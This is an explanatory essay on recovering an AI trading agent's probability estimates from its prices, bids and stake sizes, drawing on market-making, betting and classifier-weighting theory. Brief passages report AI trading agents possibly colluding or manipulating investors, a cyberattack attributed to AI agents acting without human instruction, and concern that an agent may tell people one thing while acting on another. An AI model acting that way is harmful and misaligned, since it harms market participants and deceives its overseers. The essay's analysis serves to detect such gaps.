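# Inferring an AI Agent's Probability Estimates from Its Prices, Bids and Trades

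## The problem of inferring a belief from a profit-seeking action

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and its rival Polymarket list such contracts on politics, sports, economic data and the weather. If an event has a 60% chance, the contract pays 60 cents on average, so people often read market prices as forecasts. This reading has some merit in a busy market, where many traders have pushed the price up and down, but it works badly for prices posted by a single trader, who chooses them to make money.

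Suppose an AI agent thinks there is a 70% chance that tomorrow's high in New York will pass 90°F. It offers to sell a contract on that outcome at $0.78 and to buy it at $0.61. A trader who keeps both kinds of offer open is called a market maker. The agent's ask quote is $0.78, its bid quote is $0.61, and the 17-cent difference is the spread.

Both quotes differ from the agent's estimate, but neither is a lie, because an offer to sell at $0.78 commits the agent to a trade and asserts nothing about the weather. If the agent sold at its estimate of $0.70, it would break even on average against buyers who knew no more than it did, and it would lose to buyers who had seen a better weather forecast. This loss is called adverse selection, and it arises because better-informed people choose when to trade. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) credits the economists Glosten and Milgrom with showing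 that adverse selection alone produces a spread, even for a market maker with no processing costs and no worry about its inventory, the position it already holds. In their model, as *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) describes it, the market maker sets each quote so that it will not regret the trade if someone accepts. Even the midpoint of the two quotes, $0.695, differs slightly from the estimate, and an agent eager to sell off a large inventory might put both quotes below its estimate.

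Shading means moving a price, bid or report away from one's own estimate because doing so is profitable. It is often easier to study in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), than in probabilities. The agent's 70% estimate has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 2.33, or 0.85. A probability of one half has log-odds of zero, and the scale has no limit in either direction. On this scale, the ask quote of $0.78 is about 0.4 above the estimate and the bid quote of $0.61 is about 0.4 below it, so the agent has shaded by roughly the same amount each way, although the distances in cents differ.

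### The formal problem

Write Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. The agent has a belief p, meaning the probability of Y = 1 on which it acts. It has an objective U, which may be plain profit or something more cautious, and an expectation g of how other people will respond to whatever it does. Its circumstances x include its cash, its inventory, the fees and the current prices. Out of the actions open to it, the agent picks

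a* = argmax over a of E[ U(a, Y, R; x) ]

where the average runs over the event Y, weighted by p, and over other people's responses R, weighted by g. An observer sees a*, usually knows part of x, and wants p. Inversion means computing which values of p would have made a* the best choice. If only one value would, then the data and the observer's assumptions about U, g and x together identify the belief.

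Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, give a concrete case. Their trading agent, Raven-Agent, first produces a probability p for a contract with price q. A separate trading policy then turns p, the price, the time left, the available liquidity, the bankroll W and the current portfolio into a decision to trade or skip, and a stake s. The stake follows a quarter of the Kelly bet, which is the bet that maximises the long-run growth of wealth:

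s = ¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) × W, when p is above q.

Suppose an agent stakes a quarter of the full Kelly bet. With a bankroll (W) of $1,000, a price (q) of $0.50 and a belief (p) of 70%, its stake (s) is $100. An observer who knows the rule can calculate the belief from the stake: p = q + 4(s/W)(1 − q) = 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.70. An observer who wrongly assumes the full Kelly bet gets 0.55 from the same $100 and can't detect the mistake from the trade alone. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) made the general point that people's observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers therefore tend to assume the expectations, but Manski thought it better to measure them.

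The expectation g matters as much as the objective. In the experimental market of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), each AI trader receives a prompt to assign its own subjective probability to the outcome. One trader also reasoned that others would see the price move and might update their beliefs. Such a trader may trade less than its estimate alone would justify, to avoid giving its information away. In bargaining, how the agent updates its own beliefs is a further unknown. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI price negotiators, treats the agent's policy as including both how it updates its belief about the other side and how it chooses offers. Someone who sees only the offers sees the combined result.

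The same problem arises in auctions, where the observer sees a buyer's bid but wants to know its valuation, which is what the item is worth to the buyer. If the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, a buyer who bids its full valuation gains nothing by winning, so it has an incentive to bid less. For an event contract, the valuation of a buyer who cares only about average profit is the buyer's probability for the event, in dollars.

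### Which probability

The agent's belief is easy to confuse with two other numbers. The first is the true probability of the event. This is uncontroversial for a fair die, but for tomorrow's weather it depends on how much of the state of the atmosphere one treats as settled, and some philosophers deny that one-off events have a true probability at all. The second is the best available forecast, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from the agent's information. Suppose the weather data in the New York agent's feed support a forecast of 75%, but the agent gives the feed too little weight and trades as though the chance were 70%. An inference method should then return 70%, the acted-on probability, even though 75% is the better forecast.

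The gap between these numbers can be large. Wang and colleagues scored Raven-Agent's archived forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The forecasts scored 0.329, worse than the 0.25 the agent would have scored by giving 50% every time. Selection may explain part of this, since the archive holds contracts on which the agent disagreed with the market enough to want a trade. Still, the agent used these poor forecasts to make its decisions, so a perfect inversion of its stakes would recover them.

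An agent can also fail to act on information it has. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,400 closed positions that AI agents had taken on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, mostly with simulated money at live prices. It sorts the positions into six bands by the market's volatility over the previous day. Median leverage (the size of a position relative to the money backing it) was 5.0 in every band. Yet the share of positions that ended in liquidation, where the exchange forcibly closes a losing position, was 0.7% in the least volatile band and 4.3% in the most volatile. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, the agents wrote out how far the price was from the point of liquidation, but this didn't change the size they chose.

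Configuration largely drove the leverage, with each step on a user-controlled risk slider raising it by about 0.4. An observer who took an agent's leverage as a judgement of risk would mostly recover the user's settings. This difficulty is more basic than shading, because inversion assumes that a belief about the event entered the decision, and there is little sign that one did in these agents' choice of leverage. The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether language models have a single belief that governs both their statements and their bets.

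### AI agents in real markets

AI agents already trade for ordinary customers. On 29 September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, and reported that customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for outside AI agents since May. Agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, but that figure counts every kind of tool use, so it is a poor guide to the number of trades. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models and give instructions in plain English.

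*Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the growth on Kalshi and Polymarket to sports. In September, the investing app Public began letting its customers' AI agents trade event contracts on Kalshi. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how the agent turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer must approve before they run. A trade made under such a rule may reflect a threshold the customer had in mind rather than any forecast by the model.

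Researchers have given models more freedom. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, with decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed recorded Kalshi markets to a much smaller model and told it to maximise profit and look for prices that seemed wrong compared with its own probability estimates. Its orders could include a side, a size and sometimes a price limit, but had no field for those estimates.

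### Who wants the estimate

An agent's owner wants to know its probability estimates to work out what to fix. An agent can lose money because its forecasts are bad or because it trades badly on good ones, and the account balance does not show which. Wang and colleagues ran five trading policies on the same archived forecasts. One lost 55.5% of the money staked and another gained 15.9%. The forecasts cannot explain this difference because every policy used the same ones, though the archive held only 59 decisions and the ranking of the policies could easily change with more data. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the same six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter period and could search for their own markets. That gap is a reason for caution about the study's more hopeful view of profit as a measure of prediction.

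To a regulator, the same price can reflect an honest error or a scheme. Jakubowski (2026) reported in November, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) covers research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. An agent that buys at $0.80 expects to profit from the event if it is acting on a probability of 85%, but if it is acting on 60%, it must expect to profit from something else, perhaps from the people who will follow it.

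Securities law often depends on scienter, or guilty knowledge. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall of Davis Polk asks what could replace it if no person is behind a financial crime. He was responding to a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out without human instruction. Recovering an agent's probability estimate would not settle whether an AI can have guilty knowledge, but it could show that the agent had told buyers one thing and traded on another. A safety researcher would also want to find out whether an agent that reports to humans on its own work says one thing and acts on another.

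People who trade with an agent can gain by inferring its valuation. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), an AI buyer talks to an AI seller of headphones, and a separate model then reads the transcript and estimates the most the buyer would have paid. A seller with a good estimate could set its price accordingly. Such inference can therefore harm the agent's owner as well as help, and it gives the agent a reason to hide its valuation.

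### Evidence beyond the price

An observer with access to the agent can ask for its estimate, but reporting a probability is also an action, so the agent may shade its answer too. A proper scoring rule removes one reason to do so, because it pays for forecasts in a way that maximises the agent's expected payment when it reports its true probability. For example, the observer could pay the agent 1 − (r − Y)² for a report r, where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent's belief is p, its expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which is largest when r equals p. The New York agent would earn 0.0064 less on average by reporting 0.78 instead of 0.70.

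This works only if the scoring payment is the only effect of the report that the agent cares about. Zhang and colleagues write that a scoring rule of this general type gives traders on Kalshi and Polymarket their incentive to be truthful. That seems overstated, because both exchanges run order books, in which traders post offers to one another and keep whatever margin they can get. The New York agent's quotes would make sense there.

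An observer may also be able to examine the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as the chance of an event, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the quantity, but not that the agent acts on it. Barton and colleagues found that a probe could slightly improve predictions of which positions would end in liquidation, but it read the activations of a smaller model than the one that made the trades. They say the result does not mean "the agent knew".

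There are five main ways to find the probability an agent acts on. An observer can invert the agent's pricing or bidding rule, or vary the offers it faces and see where its choices switch. With more access, the observer can ask the agent for its probability and check the answer against its actions, or train a probe on its activations. A developer can also build the agent, as Wang and colleagues did, to produce its forecast as a separate number before applying any trading rule.

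## Why a single action does not fix a probability

Suppose an agent will pay at most $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 if New York's high temperature is above 90°F. This implies that the agent puts the chance at 60% if a dollar is worth the same to it on a hot day as on a cool one, but at only 50% if a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to it on a hot day.

To see why, write q for the price and p for the belief. Let w be the value of an extra dollar when the event happens, divided by its value when the event doesn't happen. A buyer gains 1 − q if the event happens and loses q if it doesn't, so buying is worthwhile as long as

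p × w × (1 − q) ≥ (1 − p) × q.

At the highest price the agent will pay, the two sides are equal, which gives

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p).

The price odds equal the belief odds times the weight. A price of $0.60 has odds of 1.5, so it implies a belief of 75% if the weight is 0.5, 60% if it is 1, 50% if it is 1.5, and 33% if it is 3. Any belief strictly between 0% and 100% fits the price for some weight. The observer sees only the price, whose log-odds are the sum of the belief's log-odds and the log of the weight.

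### Betting odds as a measure of belief

Measuring belief by betting goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" and Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1930s. De Finetti identified a person's probability for an event with the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a contract that pays 1 unit if the event happens. He argued that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, an agent that would pay $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 if the day is hot, and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it is not, could end up paying $1.10 for a certain $1.

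This test can't detect the weight. An agent with a belief of 50% and a weight of 1.5 will pay up to $0.60 for the hot-day contract and up to $0.40 for its opposite. The two prices add up to $1, so they obey the laws of probability and nobody can exploit them, even though the agent thinks each outcome is 50% likely.

Ramsey saw part of the difficulty and tried to measure values before beliefs. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. If the agent prefers prize A to prize B, but doesn't mind whether it gets A if the proposition is true and B if it is false, or the reverse, it must think the proposition 50% likely. Bets on that proposition then show how much the agent values other outcomes, and those values can be used to infer its beliefs from odds. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* develops a version of this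 theory without such propositions.

De Finetti's solution was to keep the stakes small, so that winning or losing the bet would hardly change the value of money. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that this isn't enough if the agent has other money riding on the event. Suppose an agent trades for the owner of an office building, whose cooling bill takes a third of the account on a hot day, leaving $667 instead of $1,000. If the agent maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, a common model of caution, an extra dollar is worth 1/wealth to it, so a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much on a hot day. If it believes a hot day has a 50% chance, it will pay up to $0.60 for its first contract because the contract works as insurance, and making the contract smaller doesn't change this.

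*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) repeats Kadane and Winkler's comparison of three ways to measure a probability. The first offers the agent a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known probability. The second is a scoring rule, and the third is a promissory note, which is much like an event contract. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent, all three return its true belief. If the value of extra dollars varies but the agent has no outside stakes, only the choice of prizes is exact, though the other two become accurate as the payments shrink towards zero. If the value varies and the agent has outside stakes, all three can be wrong.

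### When the event changes what money is worth

An observer could look up the building owner's cooling bill. It's harder to find out whether the event changes the value of money other than by changing wealth, which economists call state-dependent utility. For example, a developer might give an agent an objective that multiplies profits on hot days by 1.5.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed this problem in 1990, and a change of currency illustrates it. Suppose an agent sees a 50% chance that Congress will pass a law favourable to cryptocurrency. It expects a bitcoin to be worth $150,000 if the law passes and $100,000 if it doesn't, and it values dollars equally either way. The agent will pay up to $0.50 for a contract that pays $1 if the law passes. But it will pay up to 0.006 bitcoin for a contract that pays 0.01 bitcoin if the law passes, because a bitcoin would be worth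 1.5 times as much if it wins the bet as if it loses. An observer who treats these prices as probabilities would infer 50% from the dollar bet and 60% from the bitcoin bet.

An observer who saw both kinds of bet could work out at least the relative exchange rates the agent expects. But the bets wouldn't show which currency has the constant value, or whether either does. In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011) return to the units in which people settle gains and losses, and argue that a probability inferred from an agent's preferences is only one of many that fit those preferences.

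Belief and value affect the agent's decision only through their product. If an observer halves the agent's assumed belief odds and doubles the assumed weight on value, every predicted choice stays the same, so more bets of the same kind don't help separate the two.

### What would separate belief from value

Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) observe in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* that theorists stress the need for strong extra assumptions, or for adjustments to what people report, to recover a probability. How strong the assumptions must be depends on where the weight comes from.

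An observer who can vary an agent's outside stakes can separate the effect of wealth from that of belief. Suppose the building owner's agent puts the probability of a hot day at 50%, while a second agent puts it at 60% and has $1,000 in any weather. Both maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, and both will pay up to $0.60 for a first contract. If each is promised an extra $100 on a hot day, then at a price of $0.50 the building owner's agent will buy 100 fewer contracts than before, and the second agent will buy 80 fewer. The second agent cuts back less because it thinks a cool day is less likely, so it has less reason to shift money from the hot outcome to the cool one.

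A third agent might also have $1,000 in any weather, but have a belief of 50% and an objective that counts hot days 1.5 times. It would cut its purchases by 80, just like the agent with a belief of 60%. The observer must therefore either know the payoffs or assume something about them. Observers usually assume that a dollar has the same value whether or not the event happens, which is reasonable for a small account trading on tomorrow's temperature but not for a contract on the collapse of the dollar.

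Assuming that the payoffs are known is more realistic for an AI agent than for a person, because a developer who wrote the agent's objective can look them up. However, training may not have produced an agent that follows that objective.

### Reading a belief from the size of a bet

The size of a bet carries more information than a yes or no to a price, provided the observer knows the staking rule. Take a bettor that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth and stakes a fraction f of its bankroll at price q. Each dollar staked buys 1/q contracts, so the bettor ends up with 1 − f + f/q times its bankroll if the event happens and 1 − f times its bankroll if it doesn't. It chooses f to maximise

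p log(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (p − q)/(1 − q),

which is the full Kelly bet. Nethermind's *Interpreting prices as probabilities* gives the equivalent formula for the number of contracts, which is the bettor's wealth times (p − q)/(q(1 − q)).

If an agent stakes a quarter of its bankroll at a price of $0.40, and that is the full amount the Kelly rule recommends, its implied probability is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 55%. If the agent stakes only half of what the rule recommends, the same stake implies a probability of 70%. If it stakes only a quarter of the recommended amount, as Raven-Agent did, the same stake implies certainty.

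A second bet would narrow this down. If the agent started over at a price of $0.55 with the same information, the full-Kelly bettor with a belief of 55% would stake nothing, while the half-Kelly bettor with a belief of 70% would stake about 17% of its bankroll.

A risk-neutral bettor, which cares only about average profit, reveals much less. It expects to earn p/q − 1 per dollar staked, where p is its probability and q is the price. It stakes everything it can if that number is positive and nothing if it is negative, so a full stake at $0.40 shows only that it puts the probability above 40%. An agent told only to maximise profit may behave like this, and the size of its position may then reflect the exchange's limits or its own cash.

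The price an agent would pay for one more contract after it has finished trading can also be misleading. Suppose the full-Kelly bettor has $1,000 and a belief of 55%. At $0.40 it spends $250 on 625 contracts, which leaves it with $1,375 if the event happens and $750 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is now worth only 0.545 times as much to it if the event happens as if it doesn't. Multiplying the belief odds of 1.22 by 0.545 gives odds of 0.67, which correspond to a price of $0.40. The most the agent will pay for another contract is therefore the market price. The same would be true if its belief were 45% or 65%, but it would hold a different number of contracts, so its belief shows in the size of its holding. Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme distortions in a market at equilibrium, where traders have already adjusted their positions.

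### Agents with an unknown decision rule

These calculations all assume that the agent chooses sensibly according to some rule. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about a person's goals without this assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which assigns values to actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases.

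Their first result, which is almost trivial, is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person in more situations need not help, since the same argument applies to whatever they do next.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. An explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations are barely longer than that description: that the person has no goals and just acts this way, that they value doing exactly what they do, or that they hate everything they do and always choose the worst option.

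A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate compared with wine. Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

The formal part of this argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation can be short. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a plausible conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the first result doesn't depend on it.

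The same construction works for beliefs. An agent that follows the rule "pay up to $0.60 whatever the forecast" could hold any forecast. Such a rule is plausible, given how little the agents on Hyperliquid adjusted their leverage in response to volatility.

Armstrong and Mindermann think inference may still be possible, but they conclude that it requires what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. Inference may be easier for an AI agent's developer, because part of the planner can be ordinary code. For example, nobody has to infer Raven-Agent's staking rule from its bets. But if a language model goes straight from a prompt to an order, there is no separate rule to read.

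### Classifiers trained with a known weight

In one common machine-learning setting, the developer knows the rule and can infer the probability exactly from the model's output. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. It gives each X-ray a score q between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is normally −log q if the patient has pneumonia and −log(1 − q) otherwise. This penalty is a proper scoring rule with the sign reversed, so its average is smallest when q equals the probability of pneumonia.

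Developers often multiply the penalty on positive cases by a weight w, because such cases are rare or because missing one is costly. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected penalty becomes

−w p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

It is smallest when

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

In odds, this is q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p), the same equation as for the agent's highest price. The inverse is p = q/(q + w(1 − q)). With a weight of 4, a score of 0.50 means a probability of 20%. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that with more than two categories, the best score for each category is its probability times its weight, divided by the sum of these products over all categories.

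Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the two-category formula on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained 400 neural networks at each of three weights, equivalent to w = 1, 9 and 99. For each image, they averaged the scores of 80 networks that had not trained on it. They then sorted the images into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with its actual rate of pneumonia.

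Only the unweighted networks' scores matched the pneumonia rates. The other networks' scores were too high, by about as much as the formula predicts. At a weight of 99, for example, the formula turns a 5% chance of pneumonia into a score of 0.84. When Caplin and colleagues inverted the formula, the corrected scores closely matched the pneumonia rates at all three weights.

This is good evidence that the inversion works for these networks, but the averaging probably helped. Single deep networks are often overconfident, and the formula would carry that error into the corrected score. The test also compares the corrected scores only with the image labels, not with anything inside the networks. Caplin and colleagues say only that the networks behave as if they form a belief and then distort it.

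An observer must also know how the developer chose the training data. Removing some negative cases can raise the scores, just as weighting does. The standard correction is algebraically equivalent to the one for weights, although removing cases and weighting them may affect training differently.

The scores must also be precise. At a weight of 99, a score that rounds to 0.99 could mean a probability anywhere from 40% to 67%. If the classifier reported only whether its score was above one half, an observer would learn only whether the probability was above 1%.

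The weight affects what a network learns as well as how it scores. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) again found that the scores followed the formula. But networks trained with a lower weight on pneumonia did better after adjustment, even when the researchers judged them by the higher weight. Autor and colleagues compared training at a weight of 99 with training without weights and applying the formula afterwards. The second method reduced the average weighted penalty from 0.805 to 0.749 for pneumonia, and from 0.033 to 0.024 for cats in a standard set of small images. The gains in the final classifications were smaller, and in some tests there were none.

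Their explanation is that, with a large weight, telling many cases apart does little to reduce the network's penalty. At a weight of 99, the best score is 0.990 for a 50% chance of pneumonia and 0.997 for an 80% chance, so a network that confuses the two incurs only a small extra penalty. Inverting its scores would recover the probabilities it acts on, even where another network could have learned better ones from the same X-rays.

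## Recovering a probability from quotes and odds

Someone watching a market maker or bookmaker usually has to work out why it would move its prices away from its probabilities, and by how much. It may be guarding against customers who know more than it does, trying to reduce a position it holds, or taking advantage of customers who will overpay. By contrast, the developer of a pneumonia classifier can look up the weight that pushed its scores away from its probabilities.

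### Guarding against better-informed traders

In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) considered a market maker whose only worry is trading with better-informed customers. Competition leaves it expecting to break even on every trade, so its spread is just wide enough for its gains from ordinary customers to cover its losses to better-informed ones.

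Roşu (2022), in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, describes a version in which the asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 1, like an event contract. Suppose a share m of traders already know the outcome, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. If the event is going to happen, the next order is a purchase with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If it isn't, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − m)/2. To break even on a sale, the agent must charge the probability it would give the event after learning that the next customer wants to buy. By Bayes' rule,

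ask/(1 − ask) = p/(1 − p) × (1 + m)/(1 − m).

The same reasoning for a customer who wants to sell gives

bid/(1 − bid) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m)/(1 + m).

If the agent's belief is 70% and a fifth of traders are informed, (1 + m)/(1 − m) is 1.5. Multiplying the belief odds of 2.33 by 1.5 gives ask odds of 3.5, and dividing them by 1.5 gives bid odds of 1.56. The ask is therefore $0.778 and the bid $0.609, which round to the New York agent's quotes of $0.78 and $0.61.

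The midpoint of the exact quotes is $0.693, slightly below the belief of 70%. If the observer multiplies the ask odds by the bid odds, m cancels out, and the square root of the product is the belief odds. Averaging the log-odds of the two quotes is equivalent. Either method gives exactly 70% from the exact quotes and 70.2% from the rounded ones, and the observer doesn't need to know how many traders are informed. The correction matters more when the spread is wide and the probability is far from 50%. With a belief of 90% and half of traders informed, the quotes are $0.964 and $0.75, and their midpoint is only $0.857.

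In this model, the ask is the probability the agent will assign to the event if the next customer buys. After a sale at $0.778, the agent puts the chance at 77.8% and moves its ask to $0.84 and its bid to $0.70. An agent that only adds a profit margin has no reason to move its quotes after a sale. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such margins make trade prices bounce between the bid and the ask, so price changes tend to reverse, while adverse selection alone doesn't cause reversals. In *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, Glosten and Harris (1988) used New York Stock Exchange trade prices to split the spread into a part due to adverse selection and a part due to inventory costs, monopoly power and clearing costs.

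Averaging the log-odds of an agent's buying and selling prices can give the wrong probability when the gap between them is an ordinary profit margin. An agent that believes an event is 95% likely and wants a margin of four cents on each side will sell at $0.99 and buy at $0.91. The midpoint of those prices recovers the 95%, while averaging their log-odds gives 96.9%.

The method also depends on uninformed traders buying as often as they sell, which may not be true if fans mostly buy contracts on their own team. If 80% of the uninformed traders were buyers, the New York agent would need less protection from buyers and more from sellers. It would quote about $0.75 and $0.51, and averaging the log-odds would return 64% instead of 70%. Informed traders who are sometimes wrong cause less trouble, because their effect is the same on both sides and still cancels. A trader who is right three times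 in four affects the quotes half as much as one who is always right.

It's harder to infer the share of informed traders from the width of the spread. Roşu shows that if the asset's value keeps changing, this share has no effect on the spread in the long run. When a larger share of traders is informed, each trade is riskier for the market maker, but the market maker also learns the value faster. Onger and Foscari (2026) find in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* that competitive spreads widen in proportion to the volatility of the asset's value, so a wide spread does not necessarily indicate collusion or many informed traders.

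Onger and Foscari also study market makers that start without knowing how likely different values are and learn what to quote through repeated play. Under some technical conditions, the average play of these learning algorithms approaches the competitive quotes. An algorithm can do this by adjusting its prices in response to past profits, without computing a probability. If it does, an observer who inverts its quotes recovers only the probability implied by its behavior.

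### Reducing inventory

Glosten and Milgrom's market maker doesn't care how many contracts it holds. The standard model of one that does care comes from a 2008 paper by Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov, whose agent dislikes risk and trades until a fixed time. It calculates a reservation price, at which it would be equally happy to trade or not, and places its quotes around that:

r = v − nγσ²(T − t).

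Here v is the market price, n is the agent's inventory, γ is its risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the price per unit of time, and T − t is the time left. An agent that holds a lot of contracts lowers both quotes, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers.

This formula could give a price below 0 or above 1 for an event contract. Dalen (2025), in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, avoids this by applying the formula to the log-odds of the price and converting the result back. Dalen states this rule without deriving it, and the paper's formula for the spread seems to contain an error, because it implies that a risk-neutral agent would quote no spread. The apparent error doesn't affect where the quotes are centred.

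Avellaneda and Stoikov's agent has no opinion of its own, since it takes the market price as its estimate of value. To study an agent that does have one, an observer can replace the market's log-odds with those of the agent's belief:

centre of the quotes in log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) − cn,

where c is the amount of shading per contract.

This is exact if the agent will hold its contracts until they pay out and each extra dollar reduces the value it puts on a further dollar by the same proportion. With n contracts, it will be n dollars richer if the event happens than if it doesn't, so a dollar will be worth e^(−γn) times as much to it in that case. This factor is the weight w in the equation for the agent's highest price, and it lowers the log-odds of the reservation price by γn.

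A large holding and a lower belief can therefore produce the same quotes. Suppose an agent believes an event is 70% likely, holds 44 contracts and lowers its quotes by 0.01 in log-odds per contract. Its quotes are then centred on log-odds of 0.85 − 0.44 = 0.41, or a probability of 60%. If it also protects itself against informed traders as the New York agent does, it quotes $0.69 and $0.50. An agent that holds no contracts and believes the event is 60% likely would quote the same prices. The agent with 44 contracts asks for less than its own 70% estimate because it is willing to sell at a small expected loss to reduce its risk.

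Knowing the agent's positions helps if its inventory changes while its belief doesn't. Suppose the owner moves 20 of the 44 contracts to another account. The agent's quotes rise to $0.73 and $0.55, and the average of their log-odds rises from 0.40 to 0.60, or about 0.01 for each contract removed. Extrapolating to an inventory of zero gives log-odds of 0.83 and a belief of 69.7%. This estimate is slightly off because the quotes are rounded to the nearest cent.

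When a customer buys from the agent, the agent's quotes rise both because its inventory has fallen and because the customer may know something. To separate these effects, an observer would need a record of the agent's trades, positions and quotes over time. The inventory effect should fade as the agent restores its usual position, while the information effect should last. Transfers between accounts are more useful than ordinary trades because they change the agent's inventory without providing any news about the event.

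*Axiomatic Market Making* (Feys, 2025) derives a quoting rule that combines the effects of inventory and adverse selection. The midpoint is the market maker's belief minus a term proportional to inventory, and the spread is the sum of an inventory part and an adverse-selection part. Feys shows that different features of the rule identify the strength of each effect. But the rule takes the market maker's belief as an input, so someone who sees only the quotes needs periods when that belief is constant.

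Older models miss some features of contracts that pay 0 or 1. Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, calculate the best quotes for an agent that wants profit but dislikes both swings in the value of its inventory and the risk it faces at settlement. Inventory has little effect on these quotes when the price is near 0 or 1, where the outcome is almost certain. Even with no inventory, the midpoint of the quotes is slightly closer to $0.50 than the market price is. This shift comes from assumptions about how customers respond to quotes, which Feil and Nendel chose as plausible and did not fit to data. The shift seems small. With their starting parameters, an agent that ignored risk would set its midpoint only about a tenth of a cent above a market price of $0.20.

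An agent trained to avoid large losses has good reason to adjust its quotes for its inventory. In Feil and Nendel's 10,000 simulated markets, a strategy that did this had nearly the same average profit as one that ignored inventory, but it cut the standard deviation of profit from 28.1 to 10.3.

Estimates of how much real dealers shade their prices vary by market. Terrence Hendershott and Albert Menkveld estimated in 2014 that inventory pushed New York Stock Exchange prices away from their efficient level by 0.49% on average, and that half of this effect disappeared within about a day. The same percentage would be about a third of a cent on a $0.70 contract, though stocks may be a poor guide to event contracts.

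Bookmakers seem to worry less about their positions. *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) tracked hourly prices and bets on about 1,100 baseball games at a large North American sportsbook. When the home team's share of the money rose by one percentage point, the bookmaker's probability for that team didn't detectably change over the following hours, with an estimated effect of at most 0.01 points. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* reports that unlicensed bookmakers also take on substantial financial risk even though they could hedge it cheaply.

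### Exploiting customers' mistakes

Levitt (2003) argues in *How Do Markets Function?* that bookmakers may set prices to profit from bettors' errors rather than to balance their bets. He uses prices from a season of American football and about 20,000 picks made by 285 people in a contest. He found that bookmakers predict games better than bettors do, and that they choose prices that don't balance the bets. This exposes them to losses on individual games, but most of the risk averages out. Some caution is needed because people in a contest may bet differently from a bookmaker's ordinary customers.

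Football bookmakers usually give the weaker team an imaginary head start, called the point spread, and offer the same odds on both sides. Typically, a bettor stakes $110 to win $100. If bettors stake equal amounts on each side, the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of the money.

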